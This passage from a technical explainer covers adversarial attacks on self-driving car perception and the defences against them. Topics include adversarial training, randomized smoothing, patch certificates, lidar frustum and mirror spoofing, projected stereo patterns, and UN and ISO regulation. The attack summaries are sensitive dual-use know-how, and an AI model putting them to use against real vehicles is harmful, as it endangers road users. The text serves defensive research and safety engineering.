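Here *x* is a training image, *y* is its correct answer, *L* is the loss and δ is a perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than ε. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss inside the brackets, and the defender trains the network to minimise the average of those maxima, which is the adversarial risk defined earlier.

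Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch of images, the program searches for perturbations that raise the loss, then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered images. Each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a seven-step search makes training take about eight times as much computation. The finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same design.

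If the search used in training is weak, the network learns to resist only weak attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined a network that encoded pixels in an unusual way and had been trained against a search adapted to that encoding. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, it classified 80% of images correctly under that search but only 30% under a stronger one. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained with ordinary PGD, classified 47% correctly under strong attack.

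The protection from adversarial training also depends on the kind of perturbation used. Athalye and colleagues note that training on perturbations with a cap on the change to each pixel gives only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. An adversarial patch exceeds any such cap by design.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a robust network's accuracy with and without an attack, but rarely the accuracy of a network of the same design after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 186 robust image classifiers. The table gives average accuracies, and its last column covers only networks whose exact design has a known accuracy after ordinary training.

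| Images and attack limit | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total size 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The best networks do better than these averages. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of images correctly when not attacked and 75.3% when attacked. For some ImageNet designs, though, Bunzel took the ordinary accuracy from an older training recipe, which may make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

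Suppose an ordinary ImageNet classifier gets every attacked image wrong. Adversarial training then loses 8.5 correct answers per 100 ordinary images and gains 46.7 per 100 attacked ones. By this rough calculation, it reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than about 15% of all images, and a car is unlikely to encounter that many. But many ordinary errors concern objects that don't affect the car's path, while an attacker chooses errors that could cause a crash. The case for adversarial training in cars therefore rests on preventing a few dangerous errors, even if it causes more errors overall.

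### Results on driving tasks

Recent tests on driving tasks show a similar trade-off. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that robust training made an object detector more resistant to attack, but that its accuracy on ordinary images was "not high".

*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) shows that changing the method of adversarial training can greatly reduce the loss of accuracy on unattacked images. Place recognition matches a camera image to stored photographs to work out where it was taken. Within three passes through the data, plain adversarial training lowered the accuracy of a network called SuperVLAD on unattacked images by 9.5 percentage points, while the paper's modified method, ARAFT, lowered it by 2.2. ARAFT's best version matched 47.3% of attacked images correctly and lost 4.6 points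 on unattacked ones. Plain training eventually matched 56.1% of attacked images, but it overtook ARAFT only after losing 14.3 points on unattacked ones. With that loss limited to 10 points, plain training matched only 21.7% of attacked images.

Adversarial training is harder for end-to-end driving networks because they contain several modules trained for different tasks. UniAD, for example, has modules for tracking, mapping, forecasting motion, predicting which areas other road users will occupy, and planning. A perturbation that increases the tracking error may barely affect the plan. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe their work as the first adversarial training of such networks in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024). They choose perturbations that increase the sum of all the modules' losses, and add them to the camera image and at the input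 of every module.

They also adjust how much each module counts in training. If *R*ⱼ is module *j*'s latest loss divided by its previous one, the method calculates

$$\alpha_j=\frac{N\,e^{(R_j-\bar R)/\sigma_R}}{\sum_k e^{(R_k-\bar R)/\sigma_R}},\qquad W_j^{\text{new}}=r\,W_j+(1-r)\,\alpha_j$$

*N* is the number of modules, *R̄* and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the ratios, *W*ⱼ is the weight of module *j*, and *r* is the share of its old weight that the module keeps. Suppose three modules start with weights of 1, and their losses are now 80%, 90% and 100% of their previous values. With *r* = 0.9, the new weights are 0.92, 0.96 and 1.12, so the module that is not improving gets the largest weight.

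This method beat other forms of adversarial training by 5 to 10 percentage points on nuScenes and also improved robustness in closed-loop simulation. In some tests, the attacker could insert noise between modules, which on a real car would require access to its computer. Sahu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the robustness of end-to-end driving in closed-loop settings had still received "very limited investigation".

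Driving researchers also use "adversarial training" to mean practice in dangerous traffic. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes a search for the driving policy that performs best in the worst traffic scenario. Some scenarios are impossible to survive, so *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* discards any scene without a safe escape. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) also generates solvable scenarios and selects among them as training progresses. Its method produced a crash rate 26% lower, in relative terms, than that of an adversarial baseline, and reached the same safety threshold in 59% of the training steps. This kind of training prepares a car for reckless drivers but does not directly protect it against altered pixels.

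### Why random noise often fails

Adding randomness while the network runs takes less computation than adversarial training and seems promising, because the attacker can't know exactly what the network will process. Athalye and colleagues tested one such defence, which enlarged each 299-pixel-wide image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, giving 12,528 possible versions. The defence's designers reported an accuracy of 32.8% under their strongest attack, and thought that an attack covering many more versions would be computationally impossible.

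But an attacker doesn't need to try every version. If *t* is the random change and *f* is the score he wants to raise, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right]=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from a small sample of versions at each step. This method, called expectation over transformation, was also used to make the 3D-printed turtle. With changes limited to 0.031 per pixel (about 8/255), it reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs.

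Another defence randomly switched off values inside the network, much as dropout does. Its designers had tested it with a single-step attack that used one random draw. A multi-step attack that averaged ten gradients at each step reduced the network's accuracy to zero with the same limit on pixel changes. Accuracy was still below 10% when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs.

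These were two of nine defences from a 2018 conference. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient was missing, wrong or too random to guide an attacker's search, although nearby inputs could still cause errors. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The remaining two defences used forms of adversarial training and did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

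They also listed five signs of the problem:

- A single-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on size still fails on some images.
- Random search finds errors that the gradient search missed.
- A larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

IGCARL, the reinforcement-learning driver that crashed less often when its attacker had a larger limit, showed the last of these signs. Researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that a defence can obfuscate its gradients without showing any of the signs. They found that obfuscation was often the main source of robustness in defences that inject noise.

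Randomness also gives an attacker a new chance each time the defence runs. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that it can make a defence less secure than a deterministic version. Suppose a deterministic defence always fails on the same 10 of 100 attacked scenes, and a random one has a 10% chance of failing on each scene every time it runs. Both fail 10% of the time on the first try. After 20 tries on every scene, the deterministic defence has still failed on only 10, while the random one has failed at least once on about 88. A car that processes 20 frames per second gives the attacker 20 tries every second.

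In a car, new random noise in every frame therefore helps an attacker who fakes a traffic sign, but it may hinder one who hides a sign, because the car gets more independent chances to detect the sign.

### From noise to a guarantee

Randomized smoothing combines the answers for many noisy copies of an image instead of relying on one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier *f* and define a smoothed classifier *g*:

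$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise η adds an independent random amount to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the class *c* that *f* would choose most often across all such copies. If *f* chooses the leading class A with probability *p*_A and the runner-up B with probability *p*_B, no perturbation with a Euclidean size below *R* can change the answer of *g*:

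$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The Euclidean size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.25, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, *R* is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.32.

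The proof considers the worst network consistent with these probabilities. An attacker moves the image by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. This does the most damage to class A if *f* has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, with A on the near side. The noise along the direction of movement follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the boundary is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A) from the original image. Moving the image towards it reduces A's probability to

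$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

By the same argument, B's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). A stays ahead as long as its lowest possible probability exceeds B's highest, and rearranging that condition gives ‖δ‖ < *R*. In the example, a perturbation of size 0.2 could reduce A's probability from 90% to 68.5%, but A would still be ahead.

This radius is the margin bound *m*/(2*L*) from the discussion of planners, where the margin *m* is the gap between Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) and Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) and the Lipschitz constant *L* is 1/σ. Smoothing sets *L* directly, which avoids the very loose bounds for ordinary networks. For planners, Bouzidi and colleagues suggest training the scoring network to produce larger margins.

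An attacker can average over this noise too, but the proof covers every perturbation smaller than *R*, no matter how the attacker finds it. Cohen and colleagues also proved that *R* is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from *p*_A and *p*_B alone.

Smoothing works only if *f* can classify noisy images, so engineers add the same noise during training. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more detail. The table shows the best results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed network classifies correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated radius.

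| Noise σ | Accuracy without attack | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

### The guarantee on a camera image

A colour image of 256 × 1024 pixels has 786,432 values. Changing every value by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of (8/255) × √786,432, or about 27.8, which is 87 times the certified radius of 0.32. An attacker who stays within that radius can change only about 6,700 values, fewer than 1%, by one brightness level each. Rounding continuous brightness values to 256 levels typically moves an image by about 1.0, three times the certified radius.

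More noise would not solve the problem. If *p*_B = 1 − *p*_A, covering a change of ε to each of *n* values requires

$$\sigma\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\sqrt n}{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}$$

For this image, with *p*_A = 0.9, σ would have to be about 21.7, which is more than 20 times the range from black to white. No network could recognise anything through that much noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. But when an attack has a fixed limit per pixel, doubling the image's width and height doubles both the attack's size and, at best, the noise the image can tolerate, so the required noise would still be far too high at higher resolutions.

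The gap is smaller for inputs with fewer numbers. The reinforcement-learning drivers described earlier received 26 numbers, and an attack of 0.05 on each has a Euclidean size of only 0.25. Covering it would take a σ of about 0.2. But if the software scaled 200 metres to 1, the noise in the distance to every other car would have a standard deviation of 40 metres, so the driver could hardly judge the space between cars.

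For driving, then, the certificate covers only extremely faint digital changes. A network may well resist larger ones, but the proof does not guarantee it.

### The delay from repeated runs

No computer can run *f* on every possible noisy copy, so the software estimates *p*_A from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to identify the leading class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit for *p*_A, with at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Each ImageNet image took 110 seconds on one graphics card, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel 2.2 kilometres.

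Engineers could calculate certificates before the car is sold and use fewer copies on the road. With 100 copies, an answer took 0.15 seconds, in which the car would travel 3 metres, and accuracy was 65%. Faster hardware would shorten the delay, but driving networks can be much larger than the one in the test. Alpamayo takes 99 milliseconds to produce one output in road tests, so producing 100 in sequence would take about 10 seconds. Producing them in parallel would need roughly 100 times the computing capacity.

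The software also abstains when the vote is too close. This happened for 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can cause an abstention with a perturbation just inside the certified radius that leaves the top two classes almost tied. If the car brakes whenever the software abstains, the attack has the same effect as the underconfidence attacks described earlier.

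### Positions, boxes and trajectories

A lane-keeping network outputs positions instead of classes, but the same proof can be adapted by treating "left of this point" and "not left of this point" as two classes for the predicted lane line, at any point across the road. If the software takes the median position over many noisy copies, a perturbation δ can't move that median outside the range between the Φ(−‖δ‖/σ) and Φ(‖δ‖/σ) percentiles of the original outputs. For a perturbation of size 0.25 and σ = 0.25, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If they are 0.2 metres apart, no perturbation of that size can move the line by more than 0.2 metres. An average has no such limit, because a few extreme outputs can move it any distance.

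Object detection is more complicated. A detector may report four boxes for one noisy copy and five for the next, so the software has to match the boxes before it can take medians. A detector's certificate also has to cover missed objects, objects that aren't there, and boxes in the wrong place.

When a planner chooses from a large vocabulary of trajectories, the votes from the noisy copies are split among nearly identical ones. If the leading trajectory gets 30% of the votes and a close neighbour gets 25%, the certified radius is only 0.02 at σ = 0.25. If the software instead grouped the trajectories into safe and unsafe, and 90% of the votes went to safe ones, the radius would rise to 0.32. The safe group would be guaranteed to keep its majority within that radius, but the planner would still have to choose a trajectory from the group.

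### Certificates for patches

Euclidean certificates are unsuitable for patches. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers less than 1% of a 256 × 1024 image. If it changes each colour value by half the brightness range, the change has a Euclidean size of 43, more than 130 times the radius of 0.32. A useful certificate for patches must cover any change within a limited area.

PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, does this by covering parts of the image. It uses a set of masks large enough, and placed closely enough, that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. It then works as follows:

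1. Classify the image under each mask in turn. If all the answers agree, accept that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each minority answer and add a second mask in every position.
3. Accept a minority answer if it stays the same under every second mask. Otherwise return the majority answer.

Suppose the network would classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If the first mask covers the patch, the network gives the correct answer under every second mask. If the first mask leaves the patch exposed and the network gives a wrong answer, that answer will change when a second mask covers the patch. This holds whatever the patch's pattern. The method uses no random noise but still needs repeated runs. With 36 masks, for example, an ordinary image takes 36 runs, and checking every pair takes another 630.

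*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, reports that PatchCleanser's certificates cover only patches of up to 2% of the image. The two paper bars in the speed-limit test described earlier covered about 19% of the sign, so they would exceed that limit in a close-up of the sign. The patches that steer a car out of its lane can also fill a large part of the view. A related method, Demasked Smoothing, certifies segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. Neither method certifies that the car will follow a safe path.

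### Which defences suit a moving car

In 2025, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues also proposed a score for how well a defence suits an autonomous system. They rate real-time response, adaptability to new attacks, interpretability and efficiency from 0 to 1, then multiply the average by 5. The table shows some of their ratings, with the final scores before rounding to the nearest half.

| Defence | Real time | Adaptability | Interpretability | Efficiency | Score |
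|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking suspicious areas and filling them in | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| PatchCleanser | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Demasked Smoothing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Removing perturbations by diffusion | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.9 |

The real-time ratings are useful for eliminating slow methods. The diffusion defence takes 2.3 seconds per image, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 46 metres. Some other ratings are less reliable. The text calls certified defences poor at adapting because their guarantees cover only bounded attacks, but the appendix gives one of them, PatchCleanser, full marks for adaptability. An adaptability rating of 0.25 would lower its score from 4.4 to 3.4. Both views have some basis, since PatchCleanser resists any pattern within its size limit but guarantees nothing beyond it. The evidence listed for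 PatchCleanser's efficiency rating measures detection accuracy, which doesn't show how much computation the defence needs.

A more serious problem is that no criterion measures how well a defence withstands an attacker who knows about it. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues rate whole categories as high, moderate or low. If these ratings correspond to 1, 0.5 and 0.25, input processing such as random resizing scores 3.4 and adversarial training 2.2. But random resizing failed completely against an informed attacker, while adversarial training preserved much of the network's accuracy. Adversarial training also gets a low efficiency rating because it requires more computation during training, which the manufacturer completes before the car is on the road.

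Adversarial training is the most practical of these defences for networks that process every frame, given both its speed and its resistance to informed attackers. Patch certificates may suit narrower tasks, such as classifying a sign that the car has already located, where the software has time to run a small network a few dozen times. Gaussian smoothing is better for testing networks before release than for running on every camera frame. These methods protect against different kinds of change, which supports Houben and colleagues' conclusion that a safety case for a complex system will often need several mechanisms.

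## Checks outside the network, and what regulation asks for

No defence inside a network stops every attack, so engineers can also check its output with separate software. After DERAIL made planners return dangerous trajectories, Bouzidi and colleagues called for a safety filter of this kind. The table lists five possible checks.

| Check | What it catches | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Collision test on the chosen trajectory | A planner that ranks a dangerous trajectory first | A complete list of nearby objects and a forecast of their movement |
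| Safe-distance rule | Driving too close to another vehicle, whatever the reason | Accurate distances and speeds, and assumptions about braking |
| Fallback controller | A planner that fails or returns no safe plan | A switch that acts in time, working brakes and a safe place to stop |
| Comparison between sensors | A false or missing object in one sensor's data | Sensors that don't fail together and are aligned in space and time |
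| Consistency over time | Objects that flicker, jump or appear from nowhere | Accurate earlier frames |

### How the checks work

A collision test places the car's outline at each planned position and checks for overlap with the predicted outline of any other object at the same moment. The test does not use the planner's scores, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the ranking alone. It also has to cover the movement between positions. At 20 metres per second, positions half a second apart are 10 metres apart, which leaves gaps of 5.5 metres between the outlines of a car 4.5 metres long. A crossing car could fit into one of these gaps without triggering the test.

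The test can't detect a collision with an object that perception has missed. If the test's list of objects comes from the camera images the attacker altered, one perturbation can both hide a car and make the planner rank the path through that car first. The collision predictions in two of the GTRS planners had a similar weakness. A list based on lidar would be harder to corrupt through the camera.

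Safe-distance rules come from the physics of braking. A well-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. For a car following another, the minimum gap is

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* before it responds, and then brakes at *b*ᵣ or harder. The front car brakes at *b*_f at most. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking rates of 5 and 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 29 metres.

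An attack on the distance measurement can make this rule too lenient or too strict. If a real gap of 25 metres appears to be 31, the rule allows a gap that is too short. If a real gap of 33 metres appears to be 27, the car brakes unnecessarily.

A fallback controller is a simple program that takes over from the planner and, for example, brakes to a stop within the lane. Switching to it early enough is hard. Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s, the planner keeps control for another 0.1 seconds, the fallback takes 0.2 seconds to start, and the car then brakes at 5 m/s². The car travels 2 metres before the switch, 4 metres while the fallback starts and 40 metres while braking. The planner should therefore keep control only while at least 46 metres of road ahead are clear. Switching only when a collision is predicted 30 metres ahead would be too late. An attacker may also want to trigger the fallback,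 as in the attacks on confidence monitors described earlier.

Checks for consistency over time rely on real objects moving smoothly. Software that accepts an object only after detecting it in five consecutive frames filters out brief errors, but at 20 frames per second it also delays the response to a real pedestrian by up to a quarter of a second. A patch that stays in view, like the one on the bus shelter, can pass this check. Storing earlier detections can also prolong an error, as with the cars that remembered traffic signs.

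### Two sensors and two kinds of error

A car with two sensors can brake when either one reports an object or only when both do. Suppose the sensors' errors are independent, and each sensor misses 1 in 1,000 real objects and reports a false object in 1 in 1,000 clear scenes.

| Rule | Real objects missed | False objects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an object | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 500 |
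| Brake only if both sensors report it | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Each rule greatly reduces one kind of error and doubles the other. An attacker can cause the doubled error by deceiving just one sensor, faking an object under the first rule or hiding one under the second. In most driving, openpilot's 50% threshold for the camera network, described earlier, worked much like the second rule.

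Many newer systems combine the sensor data inside a neural network before detecting objects. The network learns during training how much weight to give each sensor, so engineers can't read from the code how it weighs them.

### When both channels fail together

Engineers often justify a second channel by multiplying failure rates. If two channels each fail once in 10,000 cases, they fail together once in 100 million, but only if their failures are independent. In general,

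$$P(A\text{ and }B\text{ fail})=P(A\text{ fails})\times P(B\text{ fails}\mid A\text{ fails})$$

The last term is the chance that channel B fails when A has failed. If it is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the channels fail together once in a million cases, which is 100 times as often. If B fails whenever A does, the second channel adds no protection.

Ordinary testing can reveal some of these shared failures. In 10 million test cases, each channel would fail about 1,000 times. We would expect 0.1 joint failures if the channels failed independently, but about 10 if 1% of the failures had a shared cause. But these tests don't include an attacker. If an attacker is present in one case in a million and makes both channels fail in half of those cases, attacks alone cause a joint failure once in 2 million cases, which is 50 times the rate expected if the channels failed independently.

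Channels can fail from the same cause even when their software is different. They may use the same camera, clock, map or training data, or the same measurement of where the sensors are mounted on the car.

### Attacks on camera and lidar together

Comparing sensors stops simple attacks. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton and colleagues (2021) tested lidar spoofing, where an attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor to create false points. Combining lidar with a camera made perception more robust against naive spoofing, because the false points matched nothing in the camera image and the software could filter them out.

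Their frustum attack avoids this mismatch. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly, so a car in the image could be anywhere inside a pyramid-shaped region, or frustum, that widens with distance. The attacker places false lidar points inside this region, in front of or behind a real car. The camera image contains a car in that direction, so the two sensors appear to agree. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the attack worked on six perception designs, three using lidar alone and three using lidar with a camera. Three specialised defences failed to detect it.

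Comparing a car's apparent size with its measured distance might catch a crude version of the attack. If the real car is 40 metres away and the false points are at 15 metres, a car at the false position should look 2.7 times as wide as the one in the image. Moving the points from 40 to 35 metres changes the expected width by only 14%, which is less than the difference in width between a small car and a van.

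A single object can also deceive both the camera and the lidar. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) questioned the assumption that an attacker can't target every sensor at once. They used 3D-printed objects, whose shape affects both the camera image and the laser reflections. Gupta and Passerone similarly describe a patch that hides pedestrians from both ordinary and infrared cameras.

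In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) propose making a car's camera and lidar detect the same nonexistent object at the same time. An infrared projector would put a pattern on the road for the camera, while a second device injected matching points into the lidar data. The attacker would need to know where each sensor is on the car to line up the false points with the pattern in the image. Both signals would also have to arrive within the same processing cycle, typically about a tenth of a second, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres.

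They simulated the result by adding image patches and lidar points to 400 recorded scenes, placing each false object 20 to 40 metres ahead. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported the right kind of object in the right place with a confidence above 0.5.

| False object | Scenes | Successes | Success rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 200 | 176 | 88.0% | 0.75 |
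| Pedestrian | 200 | 166 | 83.0% | 0.56 |
| Both | 400 | 342 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

These rates show what could happen if the equipment worked perfectly. Bright sunlight, sensor noise and the car's movement would all make the physical attack harder. Khan and Hasan took the false objects from real cars and pedestrians in other scenes, so a good detector should find most of them, as in an ordinary detection test. The overall rate also doesn't show how much the camera patch contributed. The detector, PointPillars, began as a lidar-only design, so the false points alone might have been enough. Testing lidar points alone, image patches alone and both together would separate the effects.

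The attacks in *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) need less equipment. They use mirrors, which are cheap and don't need power. A lidar calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return, as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. A parked car reflected in a mirror can therefore appear to be behind the mirror. A camera may record the same reflection, so comparing the two sensors may not expose the error.

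*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes an attack that researchers from Munich presented in August 2026. The attacker sticks a particular tape over a lidar or camera, which shifts its view. The attacker has to touch the car, but the sensors are accessible from outside. If the tape covers only one sensor, comparing that sensor with the others may reveal the shift.

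### One pattern and several ways to measure depth

Some cars estimate distance with a stereo camera, which is a pair of cameras mounted a short distance apart. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other. If the shift is *d* pixels, the cameras are *B* metres apart and their focal length is *f* pixels, the distance to the point is

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

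Repeated patterns make the matching ambiguous. Suppose *f* is 1,000 pixels and *B* is 0.3 metres. A car 15 metres away produces a shift of 20 pixels. If the car has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour. It would then measure a shift of 25 pixels, which puts the car at 12 metres, or 15 pixels, which puts it at 20 metres.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test of this weakness by a team led by Sara Rampazzi. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was, enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place.

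Researchers found the same weakness in conventional algorithms and neural networks, so running both on the same stereo images doesn't provide two independent channels. Lidar would be a better comparison, since it doesn't measure distance by matching patterns.

To defend conventional algorithms, Rampazzi's team changed the code so that it recognises repeated patterns and does not choose the wrong depth. To defend neural networks, the team modified the models themselves instead of only adding examples to the training data. The tests included a real vehicle, but the university's account gives no success rates for the attack or the defences.

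### Cybersecurity rules

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. (UNECE is the UN commission that hosts negotiations on vehicle rules.) In countries that apply it, the approval process works as follows:

1. An authority certifies the manufacturer's system for managing security risks. The certificate lasts up to three years.
2. The manufacturer assesses the risks to each type of vehicle, including every threat on the regulation's list and "any other relevant risk".
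3. The manufacturer adds proportionate protections and carries out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of them.
4. The authority tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks.
5. The manufacturer monitors attacks and reports to the authority at least once a year.

The threat list doesn't name neural networks or adversarial inputs. Its closest entries are interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects (the example given is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor). A sticker on a stop sign may fall outside the regulation's definition of cybersecurity, which concerns threats to electrical or electronic components. But the duty to consider other relevant risks is broad enough that an authority could ask about stickers.

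The regulation suggests comparing different sources of information as one protection against manipulated sensor data. This helps only if the attack doesn't affect those sources in the same way.

Each authority chooses its own minimum performance levels and shares them with other authorities through a secure database. In September 2026, a UN group was reviewing changes to the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The listed topics included vehicles built in several stages, component approvals and software updates, but not adversarial inputs.

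The regulation also requires cars to record data that can help investigators analyse attacks. A successful patch may leave little trace in this data, because the car could record a confident detection that looks normal. Investigators would probably also need the camera images.

### Engineering standards

Three ISO standards cover related risks. ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, covers managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a camera network misses a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies to AI in vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it sets out safety-related properties that a manufacturer can use to build a safety argument. All three standards guide the manufacturer's own analysis,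 and none sets a common pass mark for resistance to adversarial inputs.

An adversarial patch doesn't fit neatly into this division. The car has no broken part and the attacker never enters its electronics, yet the cause is deliberate. The striped patterns in the Florida study are an example. A fence that happens to confuse a stereo camera is a safety problem under ISO 21448, but the same pattern projected by an attacker is a security problem, even though the same software change could fix both. A manufacturer with separate safety and security teams would need to decide which team tests for it.

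### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different agreements. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 covers countries such as the United States, which must each decide whether to include it in national law. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth do.

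Both texts require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and report incidents after launch. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety agency, lists the main parts of the draft global text, none of which deals specifically with adversarial inputs.

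The draft rules rely less on strict tests and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring, according to Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The draft's general standard is a "competent and careful human driver", which is hard to apply to a patch that misleads only a machine. An authority could argue that the car should ignore the patch because a human driver would, but that comparison doesn't determine how many patches to test or how many failures to allow.

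### Where adversarial inputs do appear

In 2021, ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) and the Joint Research Centre (JRC, the European Commission's research service) published a report on AI in self-driving cars that has a section on adversarial machine learning. In another report, the JRC argued that testing procedures should account for threats specific to AI.

A UN working group on AI in vehicles is doing similar work in a draft reference document that lists the risks of AI and ways to manage them. In June 2026 the listed risks included "adversarial input manipulation", according to documents summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). France wanted to keep that risk and "unreliable uncertainty estimation", the weakness that confidence attacks exploit. Germany and Japan proposed that manufacturers define test criteria and thresholds.

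The document would guide regulators but would not bind manufacturers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group has another year to finish it, and a formal version is due in June 2027.

### Fixed tests or a safety case

In a fixed robustness test, an authority could, for example, drive every manufacturer's car past the same set of altered signs and road patches and count dangerous reactions. Buyers could compare the results, and a manufacturer couldn't choose only the tests its car was likely to pass.

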